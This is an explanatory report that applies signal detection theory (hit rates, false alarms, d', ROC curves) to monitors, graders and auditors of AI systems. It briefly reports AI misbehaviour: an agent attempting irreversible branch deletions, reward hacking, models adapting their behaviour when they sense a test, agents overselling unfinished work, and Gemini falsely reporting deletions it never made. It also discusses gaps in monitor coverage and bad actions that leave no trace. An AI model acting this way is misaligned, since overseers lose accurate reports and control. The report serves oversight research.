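# AI Oversight as Signal Detection: Hit Rates, False Alarms and Thresholds

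## Three kinds of overseer and the yes-or-no view of detection

AI oversight means judging whether an AI system's behaviour is acceptable and acting on that judgement. An overseer can be a person or a program. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human overseers for high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects the errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. Programs do a growing share of oversight because AI systems produce work faster than people can check it.

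Overseers let some bad behaviour through and object to some behaviour that is fine. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the mid-twentieth century for radar and for experiments on the senses. The theory measures both kinds of mistake and separates two causes: how well the overseer tells bad behaviour from good, and how readily it objects. People discussing AI safety often ask only whether a given behaviour "can be detected".

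### Monitors, graders and auditors

A monitor watches single actions or transcripts of a system in use and raises alarms. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs commands on the user's computer, and in its "auto mode" a second model (a classifier) checks the riskier commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the assistant to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code. The assistant listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete every one that matched a pattern. The classifier's rules block this because the request was vague and nobody can undo the deletion. The alarm here is a refused command. After a refusal, the assistant looks for a safer way, and after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops and asks the user how to proceed.

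Other monitors read transcripts after the fact. AI companies run them on agents that do the companies' internal work. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a setup in which the monitor flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers then judge it and decide how to respond. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes checks that escalate from probes on a model's internal activations to a reviewing model, then an investigating agent, and finally people who can intervene.

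A grader's verdicts are used to reward a model in training or to select among its answers. For example, a grader for coding exercises might be a program that runs tests on a function the model has written. A pass earns a reward that makes the model more likely to write similar code again. No alarm goes off and usually nobody looks at the individual verdict, so the model learns directly from any mistake. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, likens AI agents to amoral students with a mostly absent teacher. Reward hacking means collecting the reward without doing the work.

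An auditor judges a whole model. Before a release, the developer's staff or outside testers put the model through a series of staged situations, and their finding informs the decision whether to release it. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, one such group of outside testers, reports that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adapt their behaviour. Monitors of ordinary traffic face this problem less often.

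One developer may use several of these at once. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately search for problems. The same mistake has very different consequences in these roles. When auto mode blocks a harmless command, the assistant has to retry once. An auditor who wrongly fails a model delays its release, and auditors make few such judgments, so their errors have little chance to average out.

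### Four outcomes, a base rate and a threshold

A case is either bad or good, and the overseer either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below apply the error rates that Anthropic published for auto mode to 10,000 actions, 100 of which are assumed to be bad. That 100 is only for illustration and is not Anthropic's estimate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
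| Bad actions | 83 (hits) | 17 (misses) | 100 |
| Good actions | 40 (false alarms) | 9,860 (correct passes) | 9,900 |
| Total | 123 | 9,877 | 10,000 |

The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the overseer flags, here 83 out of 100. The miss rate is the rest, 17%. The false-alarm rate is the share of *good* cases that it flags, here 40 out of 9,900, or 0.4%. Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on 10,000 real commands by its own employees, but the miss rate on only 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped, so the 17% is much less certain.

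The base rate is the share of all cases that are bad. In the table it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Real base rates are hard to measure because someone has to find the bad cases to count them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to review 8,600 transcripts of coding agents at work and found severe overselling, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of sessions. That figure combines the judges' hits and false alarms, so it may differ from the true base rate.

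When the base rate is low, accuracy is an almost worthless measure of an overseer. The overseer in the table judges 9,943 of the 10,000 actions correctly, or 99.4%. An overseer that never flagged anything would catch nothing and still judge 9,900 correctly, or 99%.

The threshold is the score above which the overseer flags a case. Some monitors have an explicit one. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, a monitor scores each transcript between 0 and 1 for the probability that it deserves a flag. METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, in which the agent did only its assigned task. Lowering a threshold moves cases from the "passed" column to the "flagged" column in both rows, so hits and false alarms rise together. The row totals don't change, because the threshold doesn't affect how many actions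 are bad.

Auto mode has no published score, but it shows something close to this tradeoff. Its first stage is a quick yes-or-no check with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Alone, that stage misses 6.6% of the bad actions and flags 8.5% of the good ones, which would mean about 93 hits and 842 false alarms in the table. A second stage then reasons at more length about the flagged actions, which removes most of the false alarms but loses about ten of the hits. Because of this extra reasoning, the difference is not purely a change of threshold.

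In this report, "positive" means bad behaviour, so a true positive is a hit and a false positive is a false alarm. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention and counts a rejection as the positive response. Papers on graders usually do the opposite and treat a correct answer as the positive case, so their "false positive" is a wrong answer that the grader passed, which is a miss in the table. The terms false acceptance (passing a bad answer) and false rejection (failing a good one) are safer for a grader's two errors. If a grader paper reports a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%, the grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. In this report's terms, its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. Research on people who take advice from AI can also reverse the terms. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting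 correct advice.

### The yes-or-no argument

The yes-or-no view of detection fits into a short argument:

1. This kind of misbehaviour is detectable.
2. The developer watches all activity.
3. So the developer will catch misbehaviour of this kind.

Probably few researchers would endorse the argument in this form, but parts of it are easy to find. The abstract of *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, comes close to premise 1 when it says that reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer) "has proven effective for detecting misbehavior". The paper also proposes a metric for how well such monitoring works, so it isn't a fair example of the yes-or-no view, but a reader who remembers only the quoted claim would come away with half the argument.

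"Detectable" is a very weak word. An overseer that flags everything detects everything. Chen and colleagues came across something near this extreme when they had five language models review restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one, and a customer review that exposed the problem was always on the page. What varied was the account of checking that came with the recommendation, from nothing at all to a long walkthrough with a claim to have verified everything. With the most elaborate accounts the five models caught 100% of the planted errors. But the most easily swayed of them also rejected 96% of the *correct* recommendations, up from 58% when there was no account. Every error in that experiment was detectable, and that model's rejections still carried next to no information. (The two Anthropic models in the test barely moved.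 The errors were easy by design, so the perfect score does not carry over to misbehaviour that a system hides.)

Premise 2 is about coverage, the share of activity that an overseer looks at. Coverage is different from hit rate, and a statement about one is no evidence about the other. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), which proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers, treats the two separately. Among the claims it wants evaluators to test are that monitors run in all of a developer's internal deployments and, separately, that the monitors would detect a rogue deployment if one occurred. Even the second claim, as worded, can only be answered yes or no, and a rate would be more useful.

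Suppose a company's agents take a million actions in a week, 1,000 of them bad, and a monitor watches 99.9% of the million. If the bad actions are spread evenly, the monitor sees 999 of them. It catches 889 if its hit rate is 89%, but only 136 if its hit rate is 13.6%. The company could truthfully report 99.9% coverage in either case, and raising coverage to 100% would let the monitor see at most one more bad action. However, the bad actions may not be spread evenly. The unwatched 0.1% is 1,000 actions, so it could include every bad one.

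The two hit rates come from an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked through a coding session in which the assistant asked permission for its commands. At some point the experimenters swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. Coverage was complete, because every tester had the command on the screen and had to approve or refuse it, but only 143 (13.6%) refused. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

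The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files, though perhaps not much more, since users approve 97% of such requests in ordinary use. A bigger problem is that the article gives no false-alarm rate for either side of the comparison, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for an earlier version, so it is unlikely that the classifier outperformed the testers by blocking too much.

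The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more earlier requests, with coverage the same throughout. Psychologists call this pattern in people on long watches the vigilance decrement. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to it, which helps because a falling hit rate has two possible causes. Tired testers may have stopped telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or they may have begun approving everything more readily. Hit rates alone can't be used to tell these causes apart, which matters because they have different remedies.

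Anthropic deliberately lets file reads and edits inside the user's project skip auto mode's classifier, because users can review edits through version control, which keeps past versions of the code. The 83% hit rate therefore applies only to actions that reach the classifier. The share of *all* bad actions that an overseer catches is the share it sees multiplied by its hit rate on those. A repaired argument would need both numbers and a rough estimate of how many bad actions to expect.

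### From radar to AI oversight

The ideas behind signal detection theory go back more than a century, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, but radar work gave them a practical form. A radar operator sees blips, some from aircraft and some from noise. An operator who reports every blip will never miss a bomber. Sources differ by about a decade on when the theory developed. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* traces the ROC plot, a graph of hit rates against false-alarm rates, to radar work before and during the Second World War. Acoustics Today (2021) places the theory's origin in the 1950s at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. Both accounts are probably right, if the wartime engineers were already using the methods and the Michigan group later wrote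 down the theory.

Psychologists took it up almost at once. At Michigan, Spike Tanner applied the mathematics to the senses, and David Green and John Swets built it into a general theory of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli. Somebody who reports hearing a tone may have good hearing or may just say yes a lot, and the older methods of psychophysics (the measurement of sensation) could not distinguish the two. Anderson (2015) writes in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* that the theory measures sensitivity independently of the person's bias and allows comparison between very different tasks.

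*Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task* credits Lee Lusted with bringing ROC analysis into radiology in 1971. In ROC studies, radiologists rate their confidence that a scan shows disease instead of answering yes or no. Researchers can then calculate both error rates for any confidence cut-off.

The work on AI is recent, and most of it applies signal detection theory to one kind of overseer at a time. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring by human overseers as a signal detection task. Chen and colleagues apply the theory to language models that review other models' work, whose performance had usually been summarized with a single accuracy figure. METR fixed its monitor's false-alarm rate first, as radar engineers often do. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) applies the theory to the models' own decisions. A hit is acting when the model should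 act, and a false alarm is acting when it should not.

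## Discriminability and the ROC curve

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and signal detection theory has a separate measure for each of the two possible reasons. Discriminability, or d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well an overseer tells bad cases from good ones, and the criterion, c, measures where its threshold lies. Both come from a simple model of how an overseer reaches a verdict, and calculating either one requires a false-alarm rate as well as a hit rate.

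### Scores and a threshold

In the model, the overseer gives every case a score and flags the cases that score above the threshold. For some monitors the score is a number in a log file, and for a person it is more like a degree of suspicion, but the mathematics is the same. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies the model to airport screeners, whose impression of a bag nobody else can observe.

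The scores of good and bad cases overlap because a harmless command can look alarming and a harmful one can look routine. In the standard version of the model, each group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the two curves are equally wide. The unit of width is the standard deviation. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example that applies directly to AI oversight. Good cases have a mean score of 0, bad cases have a mean of 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0.5, the hit rate is 93.3% and the false-alarm rate is 30.9%. Raising the threshold to 1, halfway between the means, lowers them to 84% and 16%. Moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once. To improve both, the two distributions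 must overlap less, which requires means that are further apart or narrower curves.

d' is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so here it is 2. Usually nobody can see the two curves, and researchers have to work backwards from the error rates. They use the function z, which turns a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(1%) is about −2.33. Its inverse, Φ, turns standard deviations back into shares.

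Put the mean of the good cases at 0 and the threshold at t. The share of good cases above the threshold is F = Φ(−t), so z(F) = −t. The bad cases have their mean at d', so H = Φ(d' − t) and z(H) = d' − t. Subtracting the first result from the second gets rid of t:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the two means to the threshold, or t − d'/2. In terms of the error rates, that is

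c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the overseer misses bad cases at the same rate as it flags good ones. A positive c means it flags less readily, and a negative c more readily. (Stanislaw and Todorov note that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.) *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the model for memory experiments, gives convenient formulas for getting the hit and false-alarm rates from d' and c: H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d'/2 − c).

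Claude Code's auto mode has a hit rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. These give z(H) = 0.95 and z(F) = −2.65, so d' is 3.6 and c is 0.85. The quick first stage alone, with rates of 93.4% and 8.5%, has a d' of 2.9 and a c close to zero. If Anthropic had dropped the second stage and raised the first stage's threshold until false alarms fell to 0.4%, the model predicts that the hit rate would have been 59%. By this estimate, the second stage's longer reasoning adds about 24 percentage points to the hit rate at the same false-alarm rate. The estimate is rough because the 83% is based on only 52 bad cases, so the true d' could plausibly be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.0, and nobody has checked whether the two curves are equally wide, as the model assumes.

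### The ROC curve and the area under it

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows every combination of hit rate and false-alarm rate that an overseer can reach by moving its threshold. The false-alarm rate is on the horizontal axis and the hit rate is on the vertical axis. When the threshold is above every score, the overseer flags nothing and its point on the curve is in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the point moves up and to the right until it reaches the top right corner, where the overseer flags everything.

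If the scores carry no information, the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise at the same pace and the curve is a straight diagonal. A useful overseer's curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens out. The larger d' is, the closer the curve passes to the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is zero.

When the two distributions have equal spreads, d' determines the whole ROC curve, because the hit rate is H = Φ(d' + z(F)), where F is the false-alarm rate. For example, at d' = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the hit rate is Φ(2 − 2.33) = Φ(−0.33), or about 37%.

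| False-alarm rate | Hit rate at d' = 2 (AUROC 0.92) | Hit rate at d' = 3 (AUROC 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 46% |

AUROC, the area under the curve, is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a perfect overseer. An overseer with a high AUROC can still miss most bad cases when its false-alarm rate is low. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the overseer in the middle column, with an AUROC of 0.92, misses six bad cases out of seven, and the one with 0.98 misses more than half.

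The AUROC is also the overseer's expected accuracy when it sees a random bad case and a random good case side by side and picks the one with the higher score as the bad one. If the threshold is set at the good case's score, the hit rate is the chance that a random bad case scores higher. Averaging these hit rates over all good cases therefore gives the expected accuracy. Lowering the threshold from one good case's score to the next raises the false-alarm rate by the same small step each time, so this average is also the average height of the curve. The horizontal axis has length 1, so the average height equals the area.

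Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, credit this result to Green and Swets and stress that it holds whether or not the distributions are bell curves. They also count the pairs in a real example, in which one reader rated the CT scans of 109 neurological patients from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The 58 normal and 51 abnormal scans make 2,958 possible pairs of one normal and one abnormal scan. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,642 of them, counting a tie as half, so the AUROC was 0.893.

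Normal distributions of equal width give a formula as well. Subtract the good case's score from the bad case's. The difference has a mean of d' and, because the variances of two independent scores add up, a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The overseer picks correctly whenever the difference is above zero, and the chance of that is

AUROC = Φ(d'/√2)

For d' = 2 this is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. For d' = 3 it is Φ(2.12), or 0.98.

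A monitor sees one action at a time and has to decide about it, although some AI judges compare two answers side by side. Critics of AUROC in medicine likewise object that patients do not arrive in pairs of one sick and one healthy. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* adds that the area is an average over all thresholds, including many that no clinic would use. The useful thresholds can contribute very little to this average. A monitor with d' = 2 has an AUROC of 0.921, and the stretch of the curve below a 1% false-alarm rate contributes less than 0.003 of it. A second monitor that caught nothing in that stretch but matched the first everywhere else would still have an AUROC of 0.919. Some researchers therefore report only the part of the area below an acceptable false-alarm rate.

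### Unequal spreads and crossing curves

Bad behaviour is often more varied than good behaviour. If some bad actions are blatant and others subtle, their scores will spread more widely than those of ordinary work. The scores of ordinary work can spread more widely instead when a monitor looks for one specific trick and ordinary work takes many forms. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spreads particularly doubtful. If the spreads differ, d' changes with the threshold even though the overseer's ability has not changed. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough to test the assumption.

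Hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds are enough to compare the spreads of the good and bad cases. If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope is the spread of the good cases divided by the spread of the bad ones, so a slope of 1 means equal spreads. For the CT reader, counting only a rating of 5 as a flag gives a hit rate of 65%, a false-alarm rate of 3% and a d' of 2.2. Counting every rating from 2 upwards gives rates of 94% and 43% and a d' of 1.7. The slope between these two points is about 0.7, so the abnormal scans probably had the wider spread, although the stricter point depends on just two false alarms.

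Language models show the same asymmetry when the task is to tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, had three models answer factual questions in 168,000 trials and used the probability a model gave to its own answer as the score. Correct answers were treated as the signal, in place of bad cases. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The exact values are uncertain because, in a spot check, the automatic marking had rejected about 30% of the correct answers. Bad marking alone would less easily explain why all 42 slopes were below 1.

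For unequal spreads there is a substitute for d', which divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. With s for the slope, it is

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

and AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2). (Cacioli's paper prints s next to z(H), which is right only if s is the ratio the other way up.) But d_a is a single number like AUROC, and two overseers with the same d_a can have very different curves. The three monitors below all have an AUROC of 0.92. The table gives their hit rates, calculated for normal distributions.

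| False-alarm rate | Bad cases spread half as widely as good ones | Equal spreads | Bad cases spread twice as widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 14% | 51% |
| 1% | 7% | 37% | 66% |
| 10% | 73% | 76% | 83% |
| 30% | 98% | 93% | 91% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor on the right catches nearly ten times as many bad cases as the one on the left. At 30%, the left one catches more, so their curves cross somewhere in between. Which of the three monitors is best depends on how many false alarms are acceptable, and that depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses.

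Real monitors depart from the equal-spread curve in both directions. *AgentDecept* (2026) put AI agents under pressure in simulated everyday tasks, such as updating a Spotify playlist or returning an Amazon order. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota during an email cleanup, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) then had to pick out 37 transcripts with such falsified reports from 295 others. Its AUROC was 0.979. With equal spreads, that would mean a d' of 2.9 and the hit rates in the middle column here:

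| False-alarm rate | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 19% |
| 2% | 79% | 57% |
| 5% | 89% | 100% |

This looks like the monitor whose bad cases have the narrow spread. One neutral turn in a hundred scored higher than four-fifths of the falsified transcripts, but hardly any falsified transcript scored very low. Calculating d' from a single row gives 1.4, 2.2 or 3.9, depending on the row. (The last figure uses a common correction, treating 37 hits out of 37 as 36.5, because z(100%) is infinite.) The sample is small. The experiment also counted hits per transcript but false alarms per turn, which makes the probe look better than it is, since a transcript has many turns in which a false alarm can occur.

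Assuming equal spreads can also underestimate the hit rate, as it does for a probe in Gao (2026), *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The probe predicts whether a small Llama model is about to refuse a request, with an AUROC of 0.934. At its false-alarm rate of 1.8%, equal spreads would imply a hit rate of 52%, but the probe reached 72%.

Gao also produced two ROC curves that cross, by refitting the probe with an objective that rewarded performance only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold in use, hits rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The new curve is higher at that point but has less area beneath it, so it must be lower somewhere else. Choosing by AUROC would have meant keeping the original probe, which was worse at the threshold in use. Gao tried this as an exploratory step after seeing the test results,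 and a version aimed at 5% failed, cutting hits from 72% to 57%. The method may not be worth copying, but the curves do cross on that test.

*Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two heart measurements with the same AUROC of 0.74, one of them better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones. The paper recommends choosing a test with high sensitivity for screening healthy people and one with few false alarms for confirming a suspected disease. By the same logic, a monitor that only sends cases to a more careful check can run at a high false-alarm rate, while one that stops an agent outright has to perform well at a low one.

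### Accuracy, calibration and confidence

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can be confused with discriminability, but it also depends on the threshold. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first correctly calls 84% of the old faces "old" and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones "old". The second says "old" much more readily, and the corresponding rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of 2, so they discriminate equally well, but the first is 84% accurate and the second 74%. They differ only in their threshold, with c equal to 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

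Equal accuracy can be just as misleading. *Sensitivity or Criterion* tested how well gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini could decide when a request called for a tool. They scored 65% and 64% on balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of requests needing no tool for which the model used none. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, and Phi used it on most requests, including many that did not need it. They could tell the two kinds of request apart about equally well, but Gemma needed to use the tool more often and Phi less often, so the fix for one would have made the other worse.

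When bad cases are rare, an overseer that never flags anything scores well on ordinary accuracy but no better than chance on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy can still make performance look better than it is, according to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that looks for early signs of oesophageal cancer, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable number of alarms when disease is rare.

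Calibration means that probabilities match frequencies. If a monitor is well calibrated, about 30% of the cases it scores at 0.3 are bad. A monitor that gave every action the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. Dividing all of a good monitor's scores by ten would ruin its calibration but leave the ROC curve unchanged, because the cases would stay in the same order. According to Cacioli, a model that discriminates well but states its confidence badly needs recalibration, while a model that cannot discriminate needs better training or a better design.

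Cacioli's experiment also shows that discriminability can improve while accuracy falls. It varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Cacioli had predicted that this would move only the criterion, but going from the lowest temperature to the highest also raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15. The scores became a better guide to which answers were right, even though the share of trivia questions that one of the models answered correctly fell from 59% to 34%.

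In the model, confidence in a verdict corresponds to the distance between that case's score and the threshold, whereas d' describes the scores of many cases. An overseer can therefore be very sure of every verdict and have a d' of zero. Confidence ratings are still useful because they can reveal discriminability that yes-or-no answers do not show.

In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), four commercial models read short German group-chat messages, decided whether a person or an AI had written each one, and rated their confidence. Two of the models had written the AI messages. No model labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt, so judged by hit rate alone, all four look nearly useless as detectors. But the confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 ordered the messages with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, which is a d' of 0.7 to 1.8 by the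 formula above. Opus's main problem was a misplaced threshold. A cut-off on its ratings would have caught many more of the AI messages, with some increase in false alarms.

GPT-5.4-mini, by contrast, had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to rate human-written messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. A reluctance to answer "AI" cannot cause this, since it affects both kinds of message alike. Reversing the model's ratings would have worked better than any change of threshold.

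## Whether detection is graded or all-or-none

In the model behind d', every bad case gets a score, and the overseer misses the ones that score too low. Until the 1950s, most psychologists instead held a yes-or-no view of detection that was precise enough to test. They thought a faint stimulus either registered with the observer or had no effect, and that an observer who had not detected it could only guess.

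### High-threshold theory

Psychologists call the older account high-threshold theory. Its threshold is a fixed barrier in the observer's senses, whereas the threshold in signal detection theory is a score the observer can choose. "High" means that noise alone never crosses the barrier, so every false alarm is a guess.

Suppose the observer detects a share q of the stimuli and guesses "yes" on a share g of everything else. When there is no stimulus, the only way to say yes is to guess, so F = g. When there is one, the observer detects it with probability q and otherwise guesses, so

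H = q + (1 − q)F

On an ROC plot this is a straight line from a height of q on the left edge to the top right corner. Solving for q gives q = (H − F)/(1 − F), which the National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* describes as the widely used correction for guessing.

Both theories can fit the same pair of hit and false-alarm rates yet predict very different hit rates when the observer becomes more cautious. Suppose an observer has a hit rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, which gives a d' of 1 in signal detection theory and a q of 55% in high-threshold theory. The experimenter then asks for a "yes" only when the observer is sure, and false alarms fall to 2%. High-threshold theory predicts a hit rate of 56%, because the observer has only stopped guessing. Signal detection theory with equal spreads predicts 15%.

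The choice of theory also affects who counts as the better observer. The two people in Wixted's memory example have the same d', but one says "old" much more readily. The correction for guessing favors the readier one, with a q of 96% against 81%, while Youden's index, J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, favors the cautious one, at 0.68 against 0.48. Wixted points out that each measure implies a theory, even if the researcher picked it to avoid having one. J would be a fixed property of the observer only if there were a second barrier, beyond which the observer knew for certain that nothing was there.

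### Experiments on the two theories

Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected ROC curves from studies of vision, memory for words and smells, brain scans, weather forecasts, library searches and lie detection, as well as from two pigeons trained to peck at light of one wavelength. Most of the curves were based on confidence ratings. If high-threshold theory were right, plotting z(H) against z(F) would give a distinctly curved line. Nearly all the plots were straight, with slopes between about 0.5 and 1.5. The exception was a small polygraph study, where a straight line fitted badly at the ends. Swets concluded that the threshold models were invalid.

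High-threshold theory also rules out sincere false detections, because it assumes that noise never crosses the threshold. Morales, Chiang and Lau (2015), in *Controlling for performance capacity confounds in neuroimaging studies of conscious awareness*, discuss an experiment in which people said which quarter of a display contained a patch of more steeply tilted lines, and whether they had seen it or were guessing. People claimed to have seen the patch but named the wrong quarter in 11% of cases at the shorter exposure and 3.9% at the longer one. Blinks and slips of the hand usually account for at most 1%.

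Another test gives people a second try. If detection is all-or-none, somebody who picks the wrong answer out of three has detected nothing, and should choose correctly between the other two half the time. People did better than that in early signal detection experiments, but not in Yellott and Curnow's (1967) *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*. Four students saw sixteen letters for a few thousandths of a second and had to say whether the display included an S, a T or a U. Their first choices were right about half the time, and their second choices 51% to 54% of the time. Equal-spread signal detection theory would predict roughly 61% for second choices, ignoring the students' preferences for particular letters, so this is decent evidence that detection was all-or-none in that task. But the task was probably unusual. *The psychophysics of visual search* compares the theories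 across many kinds of search experiment and finds almost all the results inconsistent with high-threshold theory.

Memory researchers later reopened the dispute because a curved ROC was weaker evidence of graded memory than it had seemed. A person who has definitely recognised a word may still tick "probably" instead of "certainly", and if enough people do this, all-or-none memory produces a curve too. In *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory*, McAdoo, Key and Gronlund review two tests by Kellen and Klauer that avoid this problem. In one, people studied some words once and others three times, then ranked sets of words, each containing one studied word, by how likely they were to have seen them. When they failed to rank the studied word first, they put it second more often if they had studied it three times, so even a missed word had left some graded memory. In the other,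 Kellen and Klauer analysed confidence ratings from nine earlier experiments, and the results favoured all-or-none memory.

McAdoo and colleagues suspected that people use finer evidence only when they need it. They kept the task the same and varied how closely the new words resembled the studied ones. A graded model fitted the ratings when the words were similar, as "chair" is to "table", and an all-or-none model fitted them when the words were unrelated. The kind of model that fits a person can also depend on which variables the analysis includes. In *Benefits of multinomial processing tree models with discrete and continuous variables*, it stayed the same for only 23 of 47 people.

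Current all-or-none theories make weaker claims than the original. *The simultaneous recognition of multiple words* explains that the evidence from memory may be continuous, with the mind sorting it into a few states before deciding. Pure high-threshold theory is therefore a poor default for an AI overseer. An overseer may still behave in an all-or-none way on particular tasks, but only measurements of that overseer can show whether it does.

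### Bad actions that leave no trace

Some bad actions may contain nothing that a monitor can detect, even if it outputs a graded score between 0 and 1. In *Signal Detection Theory With Finite Mixture Distributions*, DeCarlo worked out the mathematics of this for memory experiments. People don't attend to every word on a list they study, and in the simplest version of the model, a word they ignored seems no different to them from a new one. The scores of studied words are then a mixture of two distributions, one of which is the distribution for new words.

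For an overseer, let u be the share of bad actions that leave no trace it can read, and let R(F) be its hit rate on the rest at a false-alarm rate of F. The traceless actions score just like good ones, so the overseer flags them at the rate F, and

H = (1 − u)R(F) + uF

If the overseer never missed a readable action, R would be 1 and this would be the high-threshold line with q = 1 − u.

Suppose that 30% of bad actions are traceless and the rest are readable, with a d' of 3. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the overseer catches 75% of the readable actions and 1% of the traceless ones, or 53% overall. An overseer with a d' of 2.4 and no traceless actions has the same hit rate at that false-alarm rate, but the two hit rates soon diverge as the false-alarm rate changes.

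| False-alarm rate | 30% traceless, d' = 3 for the rest | None traceless, d' = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 53% |
| 10% | 70% | 87% |
| 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 50% | 85% | 99% |

Lowering the threshold works well for the overseer on the right, but the one on the left reaches a ceiling at a hit rate of about 70%. Its hit rate rises another 15 percentage points between the second row and the last, but 12 of those points come from randomly flagging actions that leave no trace. It needs different evidence to detect those actions better than chance.

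A single pair of error rates puts an upper limit on u. The overseer passes a share 1 − F of the traceless actions, and these can't outnumber its misses, so u is at most (1 − H)/(1 − F). For the quick first stage of Claude Code's auto mode, this limit is 7%. It offers only limited reassurance, because the test included only bad actions that somebody had noticed, which excludes any that leave no trace for anyone.

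The refusals that Gao's probe missed probably still left a faint trace. The probe caught 72% of refusals at a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. With equal spreads, it should then have caught about 91% at a false-alarm rate of 8.7%, but it caught only 78%. Both points fit a mixture in which 23% of refusals leave no trace (u = 0.23) and the rest have a d' of 3.6. But that mixture would have an AUROC of 0.88, and the probe's was 0.934. The missed refusals must therefore have tended to score somewhat higher than ordinary answers, though not by enough to be useful at those false-alarm rates. In DeCarlo's general model, words that people only half attended to can leave a similarly weak trace.

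The mixture model is also an alternative to unequal spreads as an explanation of ROC slopes below 1, because a mixture produces such slopes even when every component has the same spread. DeCarlo notes that the two fit about equally well in most experiments, where hit and false-alarm rates stay between 2% and 98%. Many monitors run at false-alarm rates below 2%, so ordinary experiments are a poor guide to which model suits those monitors. However, traceless signals can't explain slopes above 1, and Swets found many such slopes in library searches.

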